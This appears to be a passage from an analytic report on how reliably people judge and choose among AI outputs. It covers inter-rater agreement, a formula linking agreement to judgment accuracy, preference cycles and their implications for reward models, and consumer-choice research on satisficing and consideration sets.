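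Lv and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons hard. Human reviewers and a language model removed reports with evident errors or disorganised citations and kept the two best for each question, because a model learns little from a pair in which one report is obviously worse. Experts would presumably agree more often about which of two reports is better if the reports were drawn at random.

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any system trained to predict these preferences, and compare their own system's 65.7% with it. That limit is probably too low, because the system has to predict the majority vote of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's vote. If experts prefer the stronger report with the same probability on every pair, 71.4% agreement between experts implies a probability of 83%. A system that always named the stronger report would then match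 the majority 92% of the time. The limit falls to 71.4% only if the experts always agree on some pairs and are equally likely to choose either report on all the others.

Judges agree less about research ideas. In Wang, Yuan and colleagues' (2026) *What Proves You Wrong*, three computer-science undergraduates compared 90 pairs of proposals from four language models and picked the proposal in each pair that was more suitable as the next experiment. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.238, which would correspond to about 62% agreement if ties had been impossible. The students reached a clear majority on only 39 of 60 pairs for which a language-model judge had given a stable verdict. Three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, so students must have called ties in the other 21.

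The students were much better at spotting a bad proposal. Wang and colleagues mixed a few proposals from a crude template in with the real ones, and the students preferred the real proposal in 11 of 12 judgments. In the students' votes, the two stronger models won about 80% of their comparisons and the two weaker ones about 22%. Judges who agree weakly on individual pairs can thus still show which model is better once researchers pool their votes.

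Agreement between judges can look better or worse than it is, depending on how they use ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two language-technology researchers rank four proposals on each of ten topics by five criteria, with ties allowed. The two researchers gave the same verdict in 44.0% of the 150 comparisons between the team's own system and its competitors. In 46.0%, one declared a tie and the other named a winner, and in 10.0% they named different winners.

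One researcher declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, and the other in at most 17%. On clarity, they gave the same verdict only 20.0% of the time but never named opposite winners. Ma and colleagues emphasise that the two avoided contradicting each other 90.0% of the time, but frequent ties make contradiction less likely. If one judge declares a tie on 60% of pairs and both otherwise pick a winner at random, they avoid contradiction 80% of the time.

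When both researchers named a winner, they chose the same one between 73% and 81% of the time, depending on how many ties they shared. This range overstates the reliability of their judgments. Every comparison included the same system, and the judges seldom preferred a competitor on criteria such as novelty, so a shared preference for that system would produce much of the agreement.

Raters can also agree almost perfectly. In Tiwari's (2026) *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored 300 answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The scores of any two raters correlated at 0.939 or higher, with an average of 0.967. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. A model that weak probably gives some correct answers and many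 that are plainly wrong, and people easily agree on which are which.

The result differs from the one for research reports mostly because Lv and colleagues removed the weak reports, while Tiwari kept every answer and so had a wider range of quality. Tiwari's correlation also covers all 100 questions, so it partly reflects which questions the model generally handled well or badly. Those differences don't help someone choosing among answers to a single question. Even so, 0.967 is remarkably high for a set that includes writing tasks, and it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere.

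### From agreement to judgment accuracy

Under some assumptions, agreement can be converted into judgment accuracy, r. Suppose the options in each pair are random draws from a normal distribution of quality, and two judgments of the same pair have independent, normal errors of equal size. In each judgment, the perceived gap between A and B is the true gap plus an error. Because the two perceived gaps share only the true gap, their correlation is spread² / (spread² + noise²), which equals r².

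The judgments agree when both perceived gaps have the same sign. To find how often that happens, take two independent standard normal draws, x and z. After rescaling, the first perceived gap is x and the second is r² × x + √(1 − r⁴) × z. On a plane with x and z as coordinates, the resulting point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The first gap changes sign across one line through the centre and the second across another, and the lines meet at an angle of arccos(r²). The judgments disagree when the point falls in either of the two wedges between the lines, which together cover a share arccos(r²)/π of all directions. The judgments agree everywhere else:

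agreement = 1 − arccos(r²)/π = ½ + arcsin(r²)/π

Solving for accuracy gives

r = √sin(π × (agreement − ½))

For 68% agreement, r² is 0.536 and r is 0.73. The chance of picking the better of two options is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The agreement formula has r² in place of r because it compares two noisy judgments, either of which may be wrong. For the same reason, people are right more often than they agree. Someone who picks the better option 80% of the time on every pair agrees with themselves only 68% of the time, because they are right twice 64% of the time and wrong twice 4% of the time.

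| Agreement | Kappa, if chance is 50% | Judgment accuracy (r) | Chance of picking the better of two random options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 68% | 0.36 | 0.73 | 76% |
| 71.4% | 0.43 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 93% |

A selector with an r of 0.73 gets 73% of a perfect judge's gain. But the plausible range for the ten participants, 57% to 78%, corresponds to an r from 0.47 to 0.88. The formula also doesn't apply to the strong and slight preferences separately, because the participants' first judgments sorted the pairs into those groups.

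Scores need no such conversion, since the correlation between the scores of two equally accurate judges is r². The nine raters in Tiwari's study would have an r of 0.98 across all 300 answers, but a lower r among answers to a single question. In the benchmark of language-model judges discussed earlier, differences among answers to the same chat prompt accounted for only 19% of the variance in quality. If the same were true in Tiwari's study, r would be 0.92 for a choice among answers to one question.

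Screening also affects these figures. The 0.73 comes from answers that a language model picked for being different, and the 0.79 comes from reports that were kept because they were good. Neither figure measures how accurately a person would judge four unscreened samples, and the difference between them doesn't show which group of people judges better.

Remembering an earlier choice inflates self-agreement. If participants remembered a fifth of their choices after three days and repeated them, 60% agreement on the rest would be enough to produce the observed 68%, and the formula would then give an r of 0.56. Mistakes that persist from one occasion to the next also inflate self-agreement. Tiwari had the language model LLaMA-3-8B score each answer three times. The model gave the same score every time for 97.3% of answers, which would imply almost perfect accuracy, but its scores correlated with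 the average human score at only 0.275.

Differences in taste lower agreement between people, and shared bias raises it. The table shows three hypothetical groups of judges, with the same rate of agreement within each group. The left-hand column divides the variance of their impressions into its sources. "Quality" means quality by the common standard, and taste varies independently between people.

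| What makes up an impression | Agreement between people | Self-agreement | r from agreement between people | True r, by the judge's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% quality, 40% noise | 70% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 60% quality, 20% taste, 20% noise | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 40% quality, 20% shared bias, 40% noise | 70% | 70% | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The group with different tastes is more accurate than the formula gives if each person is choosing for themselves. If they are choosing for a public with average tastes, the formula's 0.77 is right. The group with a shared bias is less accurate than it looks in either case.

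The formula also assumes that both judges are equally accurate. If they aren't, it gives the geometric mean of their accuracies. For example, it would give an r of 0.67 for both an expert whose r is 0.9 and a novice whose r is 0.5.

### Whether disagreement is error

Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences have often treated disagreement as noise and kept the majority's choice. Proponents of pluralistic alignment, who want AI systems to represent differing human values, object that a minority may want something else. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this happens but argue that researchers must first check whether an answer expresses any preference. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were barely correlated on several issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Other people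 care about the subject but form their preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

In one classification of the 44 cases of contradictory scores in PRISM, 25 reflect no real preference, 14 reflect a preference formed on the spot, 4 come from confusion or carelessness, and 1 reflects a real but unsettled view. The first group includes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk, but none of the 18 involving matters of opinion, contested values or creative tasks. One person gave a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model a score of 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

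This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. A link between the type of content and the classification is therefore partly built in. They also note that they can't observe what the raters were thinking.

Their distinction still matters for selection gain. If a person would have no view of two greetings even after full consideration, neither is better for them, so they lose nothing by picking either, however inconsistent their choices look. Someone who prefers one reply in three quarters of the situations where they see it has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training a model on such a preference can be reasonable.

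The most direct way to tell taste from noise is to measure how often people agree with themselves and with each other on the same outputs. Higher self-agreement, like the 80% against 70% for the imaginary judges with different tastes, is a sign of lasting differences between people. The 68.0% from the ten returning participants and the 71.4% from the report experts can't be compared this way because they concern different material. In the memory study, each participant also judged answers to their own questions, so a second person could not have judged in their place.

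Even if different people clearly disagree more than one person does across repeated judgments, that wouldn't prove that they have different values. One person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean comforting, and a clearer question might remove their disagreement. The two researchers who used ties so differently may likewise have agreed about the proposals but not about how large a difference should be to choose one over the other.

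Discarding inconsistent judges as noisy can also change the standard being applied. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for requests to an AI system, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Random errors alone would not make one group of raters more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistency measure compares the variation in a person's ratings within a theme with a random baseline for that person, so someone who draws fine distinctions among requests on one theme may look inconsistent. The removed raters may therefore include careful people with a more permissive view as well as careless ones.

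Sometimes a whole group's judgments shift together. PluriHarms contains two requests for ways to disable a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which Ghafouri and colleagues consider equivalent except in wording. One rater scored them 100 and 0, and the averages across 91 raters were 79.6 and 64.7. Noise that varied independently from person to person would have largely cancelled out in those averages. Either the wording pushed many raters in the same direction, which is a shared bias, or they saw a real difference that the researchers did not.

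## Tests of whether people's choices form a consistent order

The formulas for selection gain place every option on a single scale of quality. That works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three preferences, and no option is the best.

Preferences don't have to be fully transitive for there to be a best option. One option only has to beat every other, even if preferences among the rest form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses from a language model, where 51% of people prefer the first to the second, 51% prefer the second to the third, and 54% prefer the third to the first. Small majorities prefer the fourth response to each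 of the other three, so it is still the best.

### Cycles that come from noise

A single cycle in someone's choices is weak evidence of a cycle in their preferences. Suppose three posters are worth 70, 60 and 50 points, and the selector has 10 points of noise, with new errors in each comparison. They pick the better of two posters 10 points apart 76% of the time, and the best over the worst 92% of the time. If they compare each pair once, their choices form a cycle about 10% of the time. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

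Researchers therefore repeat each comparison many times and measure how often the person picks each option. They use three versions of transitivity for such data. Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time.

| Version | How often the selector must pick A over C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | 50% or more |
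| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as in the closer of the other two contests | 60% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as in the more lopsided of the two | 70% or more |

Thurstone's simplest case and the Bradley–Terry model satisfy all three versions, and both predict that the selector will choose A over C about 78% of the time. A rate of 65% would break only the strong version. The selector would still rank the options A, B, C, but a single quality scale with equal noise could not explain how easily they tell each pair apart. A rate of 40% would break all three versions, because the selector would usually choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle.

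### Gambles designed to produce cycles

The psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether he could make people reliably violate the weak version. For the first experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), he designed five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
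| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The chances of neighbouring gambles look almost the same on a disc, so Tversky expected some people to ignore them and take the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in chance between those two is easy to see. These choices form a cycle, even though each seems reasonable on its own.

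Tversky tested 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices leaned toward this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The first student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by his test the violation was statistically significant for five.

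In a second experiment, 15 students chose between college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Their choices again contained more cycles than weak stochastic transitivity could explain, and none of them noticed. When one student was shown his cycles, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

These experiments show that cycles can be predictable, but not that they are common, because Tversky selected both the options and the people to produce cycles. In another group of 36 students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning.

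Refining something in small steps could lead to the same problem. Tversky's example is a car buyer who adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, each of which seems worth its price. The final car costs $504 more than the basic model, and the buyer would rather have the basic one. Similarly, a person who accepts slightly more detail and slightly less clarity in each new version of a poster may end up with one they like less than the first. They could discover this by comparing the last version with the first, but Tversky points out that people rarely return to options they have eliminated.

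### Circular or merely changeable

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that when the options someone usually picks form a cycle, it may only mean that their preferences change. In their example, an academic adviser always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. Over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, yet each day she ranks the three places consistently by distance.

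Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person could have had some consistent ranking on every occasion, even if the ranking varied. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, which leads to the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just satisfies the triangle inequality. To satisfy it, someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality.

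When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the choices of Tversky's eight students, they found a significant violation in only one. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One set had updated cash prizes, the second had other cash gambles, and the third had prizes such as film rentals. One student violated the inequality significantly, in two of the three sets. The total of 2 violations in 54 tests is about what chance alone would produce.

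The test can miss real cycles in people's preferences. In simulations, it rejected 76.6% of randomly drawn choice patterns that broke the inequality, so it would probably catch strong violations. But a person who really prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who makes a mistake a third of the time, would produce the same numbers as the adviser and pass.

Later studies found more evidence of cycles. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) examined Tversky's data and four replications. They report that Bayesian analyses of these studies gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20% of participants and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. The more accurate tests now available show significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity in three of Tversky's eight students and of the triangle inequality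 in two.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate noise from preference. People take longer when they are nearly indifferent between two options, which is also when noise most easily reverses their choice. A cycle caused by noise should therefore usually contain at least one slow choice. In 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in one existing dataset, and 90% in another, every choice was faster than the person's median. One of these datasets is also among the replications that Ranyard and colleagues used, so the two findings are not fully independent. Fast choices may also reflect a rule of thumb that the person would reject after full consideration. In that case, the person has misjudged the options' quality, and the cycle does not show that quality itself lacks a consistent order.

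The gamble studies suggest that a minority of people have circular preferences when a small loss on one feature comes with a small gain on another. AI outputs can involve the same kind of trade-off, for example when each draft is a little longer and a little more thorough than the last. But studies of gambles can't show how often people's judgments of AI outputs form cycles.

### When the other options change the choice

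In Luce's model, the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen stays the same whatever else is in the set. If people are equally likely to choose draft A or draft B, adding a third draft that is a quarter as likely to be chosen as either would leave A and B with 44% each and the third with 11%. In this model, adding a draft can never raise A's chance of being chosen.

The attraction effect is an apparent exception. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, can increase A's share. Suppose A is a thorough draft and B a short one. If the system adds a second thorough draft that is slightly worse than A in every respect, A's share might rise from 50% to 60%. No strength assigned to the new draft could explain that rise. Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989, in which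 an option becomes more attractive when it is in the middle. A three-page report may do better against a ten-page one when a one-page version is also available. This breaks Luce's fixed ratio even if the three-page report's overall share falls. Chen and Jiao's proposed drift toward typical designs would have a similar result.

Researchers disagree about how general the attraction effect is. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it often failed to appear when people saw pictures or verbal descriptions instead of numbers, as did Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that one option is worse than another and not already having a strong preference. The effect is therefore more plausible for a table of subscription plans than for a grid of pictures.

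Experiments with lotteries also provide evidence that people's choices depend on the set of options. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) based their lotteries on a mathematical paradox in which the first of three lotteries is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For example, suppose the first pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7, all with equal chances. The probability of paying more is then five in nine in each of these comparisons. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, and that choices changed systematically when they added options to a set or removed them. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Michael Birnbaum has argued that changing preferences combined with errors could explain the cycles.

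### Consistent people, circular majorities

A group can have circular preferences even if all its members are consistent. Suppose three colleagues are choosing a poster:

- Ana prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Chloe prefers C to A and A to B.

Ana and Chloe prefer poster A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described the paradox in 1785. If the colleagues vote on two posters and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

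This matters for reward models because they give each response a single score. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that checking for cycles of three responses is enough. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

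In one simulation, majorities formed a cycle in about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the rankings of three responses. If three people each rank three responses at random, the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18. This probability increases with the number of responses, from at most 22% for a grid of four to at least 44% for 30, which contain ten separate groups of three. With 300 responses, a cycle is almost certain.

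The theorem covers people who don't rank completely at random, as long as their rankings come from a Luce model whose strengths stay within fixed limits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes cycles as becoming nearly certain with more annotators, but this happens only as the number of responses grows. With a fixed number of responses that differ in strength, adding people who follow the same Luce model makes cycles disappear, because majority preferences increasingly match the order of the strengths.

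### Cycles in data on AI outputs

Measuring cycles in people's judgments of AI outputs would require the same people to compare every pair in a set, preferably several times. Chatbot Arena lacks such data, because almost every prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on preparing data for reward models, reports cycles mostly among similar prompts and responses. This fits the idea that many cycles come from near ties.

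*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one Condorcet cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI systems. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. The search covered 20 combinations of three measures and many trios of models, and one cycle was enough to count a subject. The result shows that accuracy, speed and brevity rank models differently, but it doesn't show how often people's preferences are circular.

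Even a count of cycles in people's choices would need careful interpretation. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 options in a perfect order except for one reversed preference between two of them. That reversal creates 100 cycles of three if the two are the best and worst options, but one cycle if they are two places apart.

Scoring can also miss the majority's favourite when there is no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colours three to two. The standard way of training on human comparisons effectively counts how many pairwise contests each option wins across voters. Red wins with 7, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, because nobody ranks red last.

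Models that compare responses in pairs can represent cycles, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons, while scoring each response separately takes 16 scores.

### Choosing without a single best option

Choosing can still help when preferences among the top options form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and all three beat D 90% of the time. There is no best option, but D is the worst. An option picked at random from the four wins half its contests against the others on average. A, B and C each win 63%, so rejecting D raises the average win rate by 13 percentage points.

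The selector can't raise it further after that, because A, B and C are equally good by this measure. More comparisons among them may change which one survives. The measure depends on which options are in the set, though. If the system added three near copies of B, A would win 62% of its contests and C only 52%, even if people judged A against C as before.

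## Studies of how many options people look at before choosing

People often look at only a few options before choosing. Marketing researchers describe shoppers as using a quick test to cut the available brands down to a consideration set, then comparing the brands in that set more closely. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) lists measurements of consideration set size for dozens of product categories, from beer to cars. People typically considered between two and eight brands. For shampoo, the median was four out of more than thirty. In one analysis the paper cites, which brands each person considered accounted for 78% of what the researchers could explain about people's choices, and preferences within the set accounted for the other 22%.

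People can reject good options when they screen them quickly. According to Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009), Buick was the top-ranked American car in *Consumer Reports*, yet in 2008 almost two thirds of Californian consumers rejected cars from its maker, General Motors, without evaluating them.

### Three rules applied to one grid

Suppose the lighthouse grid shows pictures C, D, B and A in that order, worth 58, 48, 64 and 70 points. Suppose also that the selector sees the true quality of any picture they look at, so errors in judgment don't affect the choice.

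Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. A selector whose aspiration level is 60 rejects C and D, takes B and never looks at A. Simon gives the example of a house seller who regards any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. He considers the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, and replies that the seller may have to answer each offer before receiving the next. That reply doesn't apply to a grid, where every picture stays on the screen, but his point that satisficing saves effort still does. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for clearly good positions, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two games.

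Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a model in which the selector takes one feature at a time and drops every option that lacks it. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) explain in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* that the selector picks each feature with probability proportional to its importance, skipping features that all or none of the remaining options have. Suppose the selector gives space for a title an importance of 3, a visible storm 2 and warm light 1. Option A has a storm and warm light, B has a storm and space for a title, C has only space for a title and D has only warm light.

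- Half the time, the selector starts with the title space. B and C remain, and the storm decides for B.
- A third of the time, they start with the storm. A and B remain. The title space comes next three times in four and decides for B, and otherwise the warm light decides for A.
- A sixth of the time, they start with warm light. A and D remain, and the storm decides for A.

The selector therefore picks B 75% of the time and A 25% of the time. The order of the pictures on the screen doesn't matter, but three quarters of the time the selector rejects the best picture because it lacks title space, without weighing that against its strengths. Tversky thought that which features a person uses, and in what order, depends on the person's state of mind at that moment. Here, that variation counts as a source of selector noise.

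Elimination by aspects also treats near copies differently from Luce's model. Kohli and Jedidi give the example of two equally good recordings of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. Elimination by aspects predicts that someone who likes both composers equally will choose the Debussy about half the time and each Beethoven about a quarter of the time. Luce's model predicts that each album will be chosen a third of the time if all three have equal strength.

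Under Hauser and Wernerfelt's rule, a shopper considers another brand only if the expected improvement in their eventual pick is worth the effort, as in the earlier calculation of how many options to show. In the grid, someone who expects pictures to average 60 points with a spread of 10 expects a second picture to improve their pick by 5.6 points, a third by 2.8 and a fourth by 1.8. If looking at each picture takes effort equivalent to 3 points, they plan to look at only two. They see C and D and take C.

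That plan ignores what the selector finds while looking. After C and D, the best picture so far is worth only 58 points, so a third look should add 5.1 points and is worth taking. After the third look, at B, a fourth should add only 2.3 points, so the selector stops. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) prove in *Search and Satisficing* that when every look takes the same effort, the best policy is to satisfice, which means stopping at the first option above a fixed threshold, provided the threshold is right. Here the right threshold is about 62 points.

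### Snack choices in three seconds

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked the eyes of 41 hungry Caltech students as they chose snacks. The students rated 70 familiar snacks, then had three seconds to choose from each of 75 sets of 4, 9 or 16 pictures. At the end, each student could eat the snack they chose in one randomly drawn round.

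Reutskaja and colleagues score a choice by how far its rating lies along the range from the set's average rating to its highest. This score is the selection gain as a share of the gain a perfect judge would get.

| Snacks shown | Snacks looked at | Chose the best one they had seen | Share of a perfect judge's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 76% | 71% |
| 9 | 4.9 | 73% | 58% |
| 16 | 5.5 | 69% | 50% |

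If the ratings followed a normal curve, these shares would correspond to gains of about 0.73, 0.86 and 0.88 spreads. Going from nine snacks to sixteen added almost nothing to the gain, and with sixteen snacks the effective number of options was only about three.

The snacks the students looked at first were only slightly better than the average of the set, so peripheral vision gave them little help in deciding where to look. They also forgot what they had seen. They chose the best snack they had seen 83% of the time when it was the last one they looked at, but only 38% of the time when they had seen it four looks earlier.

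The chance that they stopped looking rose gradually with time and with the value of the best snack so far, so they did not follow a strict satisficing rule either. Even when they saw a snack with a very high rating, they stopped no more than half the time.

Position on the screen had a large effect. Before each round, the students had to look at a cross in the middle of the screen, and with nine snacks their first look nearly always went to the central one. They chose the central snack almost 60% more often than snacks elsewhere. Students got 91% of a perfect judge's gain in the quarter of rounds where the best snacks happened to be in the places a student looked at most, and 30% where the worst snacks were in those places.

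Most people spend much more than three seconds on an AI-written draft, and the students already knew how the snacks tasted. People choosing between two snacks without a time limit look at each for almost 80% longer and often return to one they have already seen.

### Searches without a deadline

People also miss good options when they have plenty of time. Caplin and colleagues had 22 students choose from sets of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions. The students had no time limit and were paid the amounts they chose in two randomly drawn rounds. They missed the best amount 7% of the time when choosing among ten amounts of three operations each, and 65% of the time when choosing among forty amounts of seven operations each.

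Caplin and colleagues drew the amounts from an exponential distribution with a mean of $4, so the average value of the best option can be calculated from the number of options. Subtracting the students' average losses gives roughly what they earned.

| Options shown | Best option | Taken, three operations | Taken, seven operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $11.70 | $11.30 | $10.00 |
| 20 | $14.40 | $13.30 | $10.40 |
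| 40 | $17.10 | $14.80 | $10.00 |

These are estimates, because the students saw only a few sets of each size, and the best options in those sets may have been better or worse than average. They suggest that the students benefited from extra options when each was quick to check, but gained nothing from having four times as many when each was laborious to check.

A second experiment recorded how people's choices changed as they searched. The 76 students could change their selection at any time, and their pay depended on what they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to keep the best option so far selected. For nearly 70% of them, more than nine in ten switches were to a higher amount, as would happen if they worked out each option fully before going on to the next.

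The students also tended to stop once they had found an amount above a threshold, as Simon's theory predicts. Caplin and colleagues estimated the threshold for simpler sums at $9.54 with ten options and $15.54 with forty, and it was lower for complicated sums. A fixed threshold for each type of set described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones. In their model of efficient search, however, the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the set, so the students were using a rule of thumb when they set higher thresholds for larger sets, not exactly weighing the effort of searching against the expected gain.

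Most of the loss came from options the students never worked out. Caplin and colleagues tested whether noisy judgment could explain the missed options instead, with students examining every amount but miscalculating, and rejected that explanation. It required implausibly large errors, and even with those errors, simulated choosers did better than the real students in large, complicated sets. Errors that large would also have produced many more switches to lower amounts.

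A pick from a large set is weak evidence of preference because, as Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, someone may choose an option without knowing that a better one is available. A person who keeps the second of sixteen drafts may never have read the fifteenth. A tool that makes users open each draft separately could log which ones they opened, although people sometimes open a draft and barely read it. When a tool shows every picture at once, a click log records only the pick, so researchers would need eye tracking to learn what the person looked at.

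### What the unseen options cost

A person who looks at only five of sixteen options, in arbitrary order, gets the same selection gain as someone offered five. When the options have a spread of 10 points, a perfect judge gains 11.6 points from five options and 17.7 from all sixteen. A judge whose noise equals the spread gains 8.2 points from five and 12.5 from sixteen.

The loss changes if the person uses a quick cue, such as a thumbnail or a headline, to decide which five options to look at. If they examine the five that score highest on the cue and pick the one that seems best on a closer look, the outcome depends on how strongly the cue correlates with true quality.

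| Options examined closely | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, noise equal to spread |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 17.7 | 12.5 |
| Five, cue correlation 0.5 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Five, cue correlation 0.3 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Five, arbitrary order | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Five, cue correlation −0.3 | 8.0 | 4.6 |

With a cue correlation of 0.5, the noisy selector does as well looking closely at five options as at all sixteen. They can't pick any of the other eleven, but they get information from the cue that their closer look lacks. This assumes that errors in the cue and the closer look are independent. If a polished opening paragraph attracts the person to a draft and also makes the rest seem better than it is, they will gain less from five options than the table shows.

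### Whoever sets the order supplies the cue

People often start at the top of a list, so the system that orders the list decides which options they see first. In Caplin and colleagues' second experiment, 53% of the students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and those students did worse when the best option was lower down. *A Satisficing Choice Model* also models the outcome as depending on the order in which people evaluate the options. Order also affects how long people search. Lu and Hutchinson (2017) found that search length changed significantly when they arranged products from best to worst, or from worst to best, by each shopper's own preferences.

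Suppose a system ranks sixteen drafts, its ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and the selector reads the top five. Those five average 5.4 points better than the full set, and the selector gains another 7.1 by choosing among them, for a total of 12.5. The system's ranking accounts for more than two fifths of that gain. If the selector had picked out the five by skimming all sixteen, the whole gain would be their own work.

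A company might instead rank drafts by how cheap they were to produce or how long they keep people reading. If that ranking has a correlation of −0.3 with what the selector wants, the five drafts are 3.2 points worse than average before the selector chooses among them. The selector still picks the best-looking of the five, so the choice may feel as free as before. Shuffling the list would remove this influence, but it would also lose the benefit of a good ranking. With the ranking that has a correlation of 0.5, shuffling would lower the noisy selector's result by 4.3 points.

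### When looking at a few is enough

Ignoring most of the options can be efficient. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* finds that when learning about options takes effort, the best plan generally leaves some of them out. Missing the best option also tends to matter less in a large set, as Reutskaja and colleagues note, because large sets usually contain several options near the top. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of four options beats the second best by 7.3 points on average, while the best of sixteen beats it by only 4.8. But if quality has a heavy tail, the best option may be far ahead of the rest, and a person who stops early is likely to miss it.

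Satisficing works as well as checking every option when all the acceptable ones are equally good. For example, someone who needs a program that passes a fixed set of tests can stop at the first one that does. Elimination by aspects works well when a missing feature should rule an option out, as when code doesn't compile. It works badly when an option's other merits could make up for the missing feature, as with poster A.

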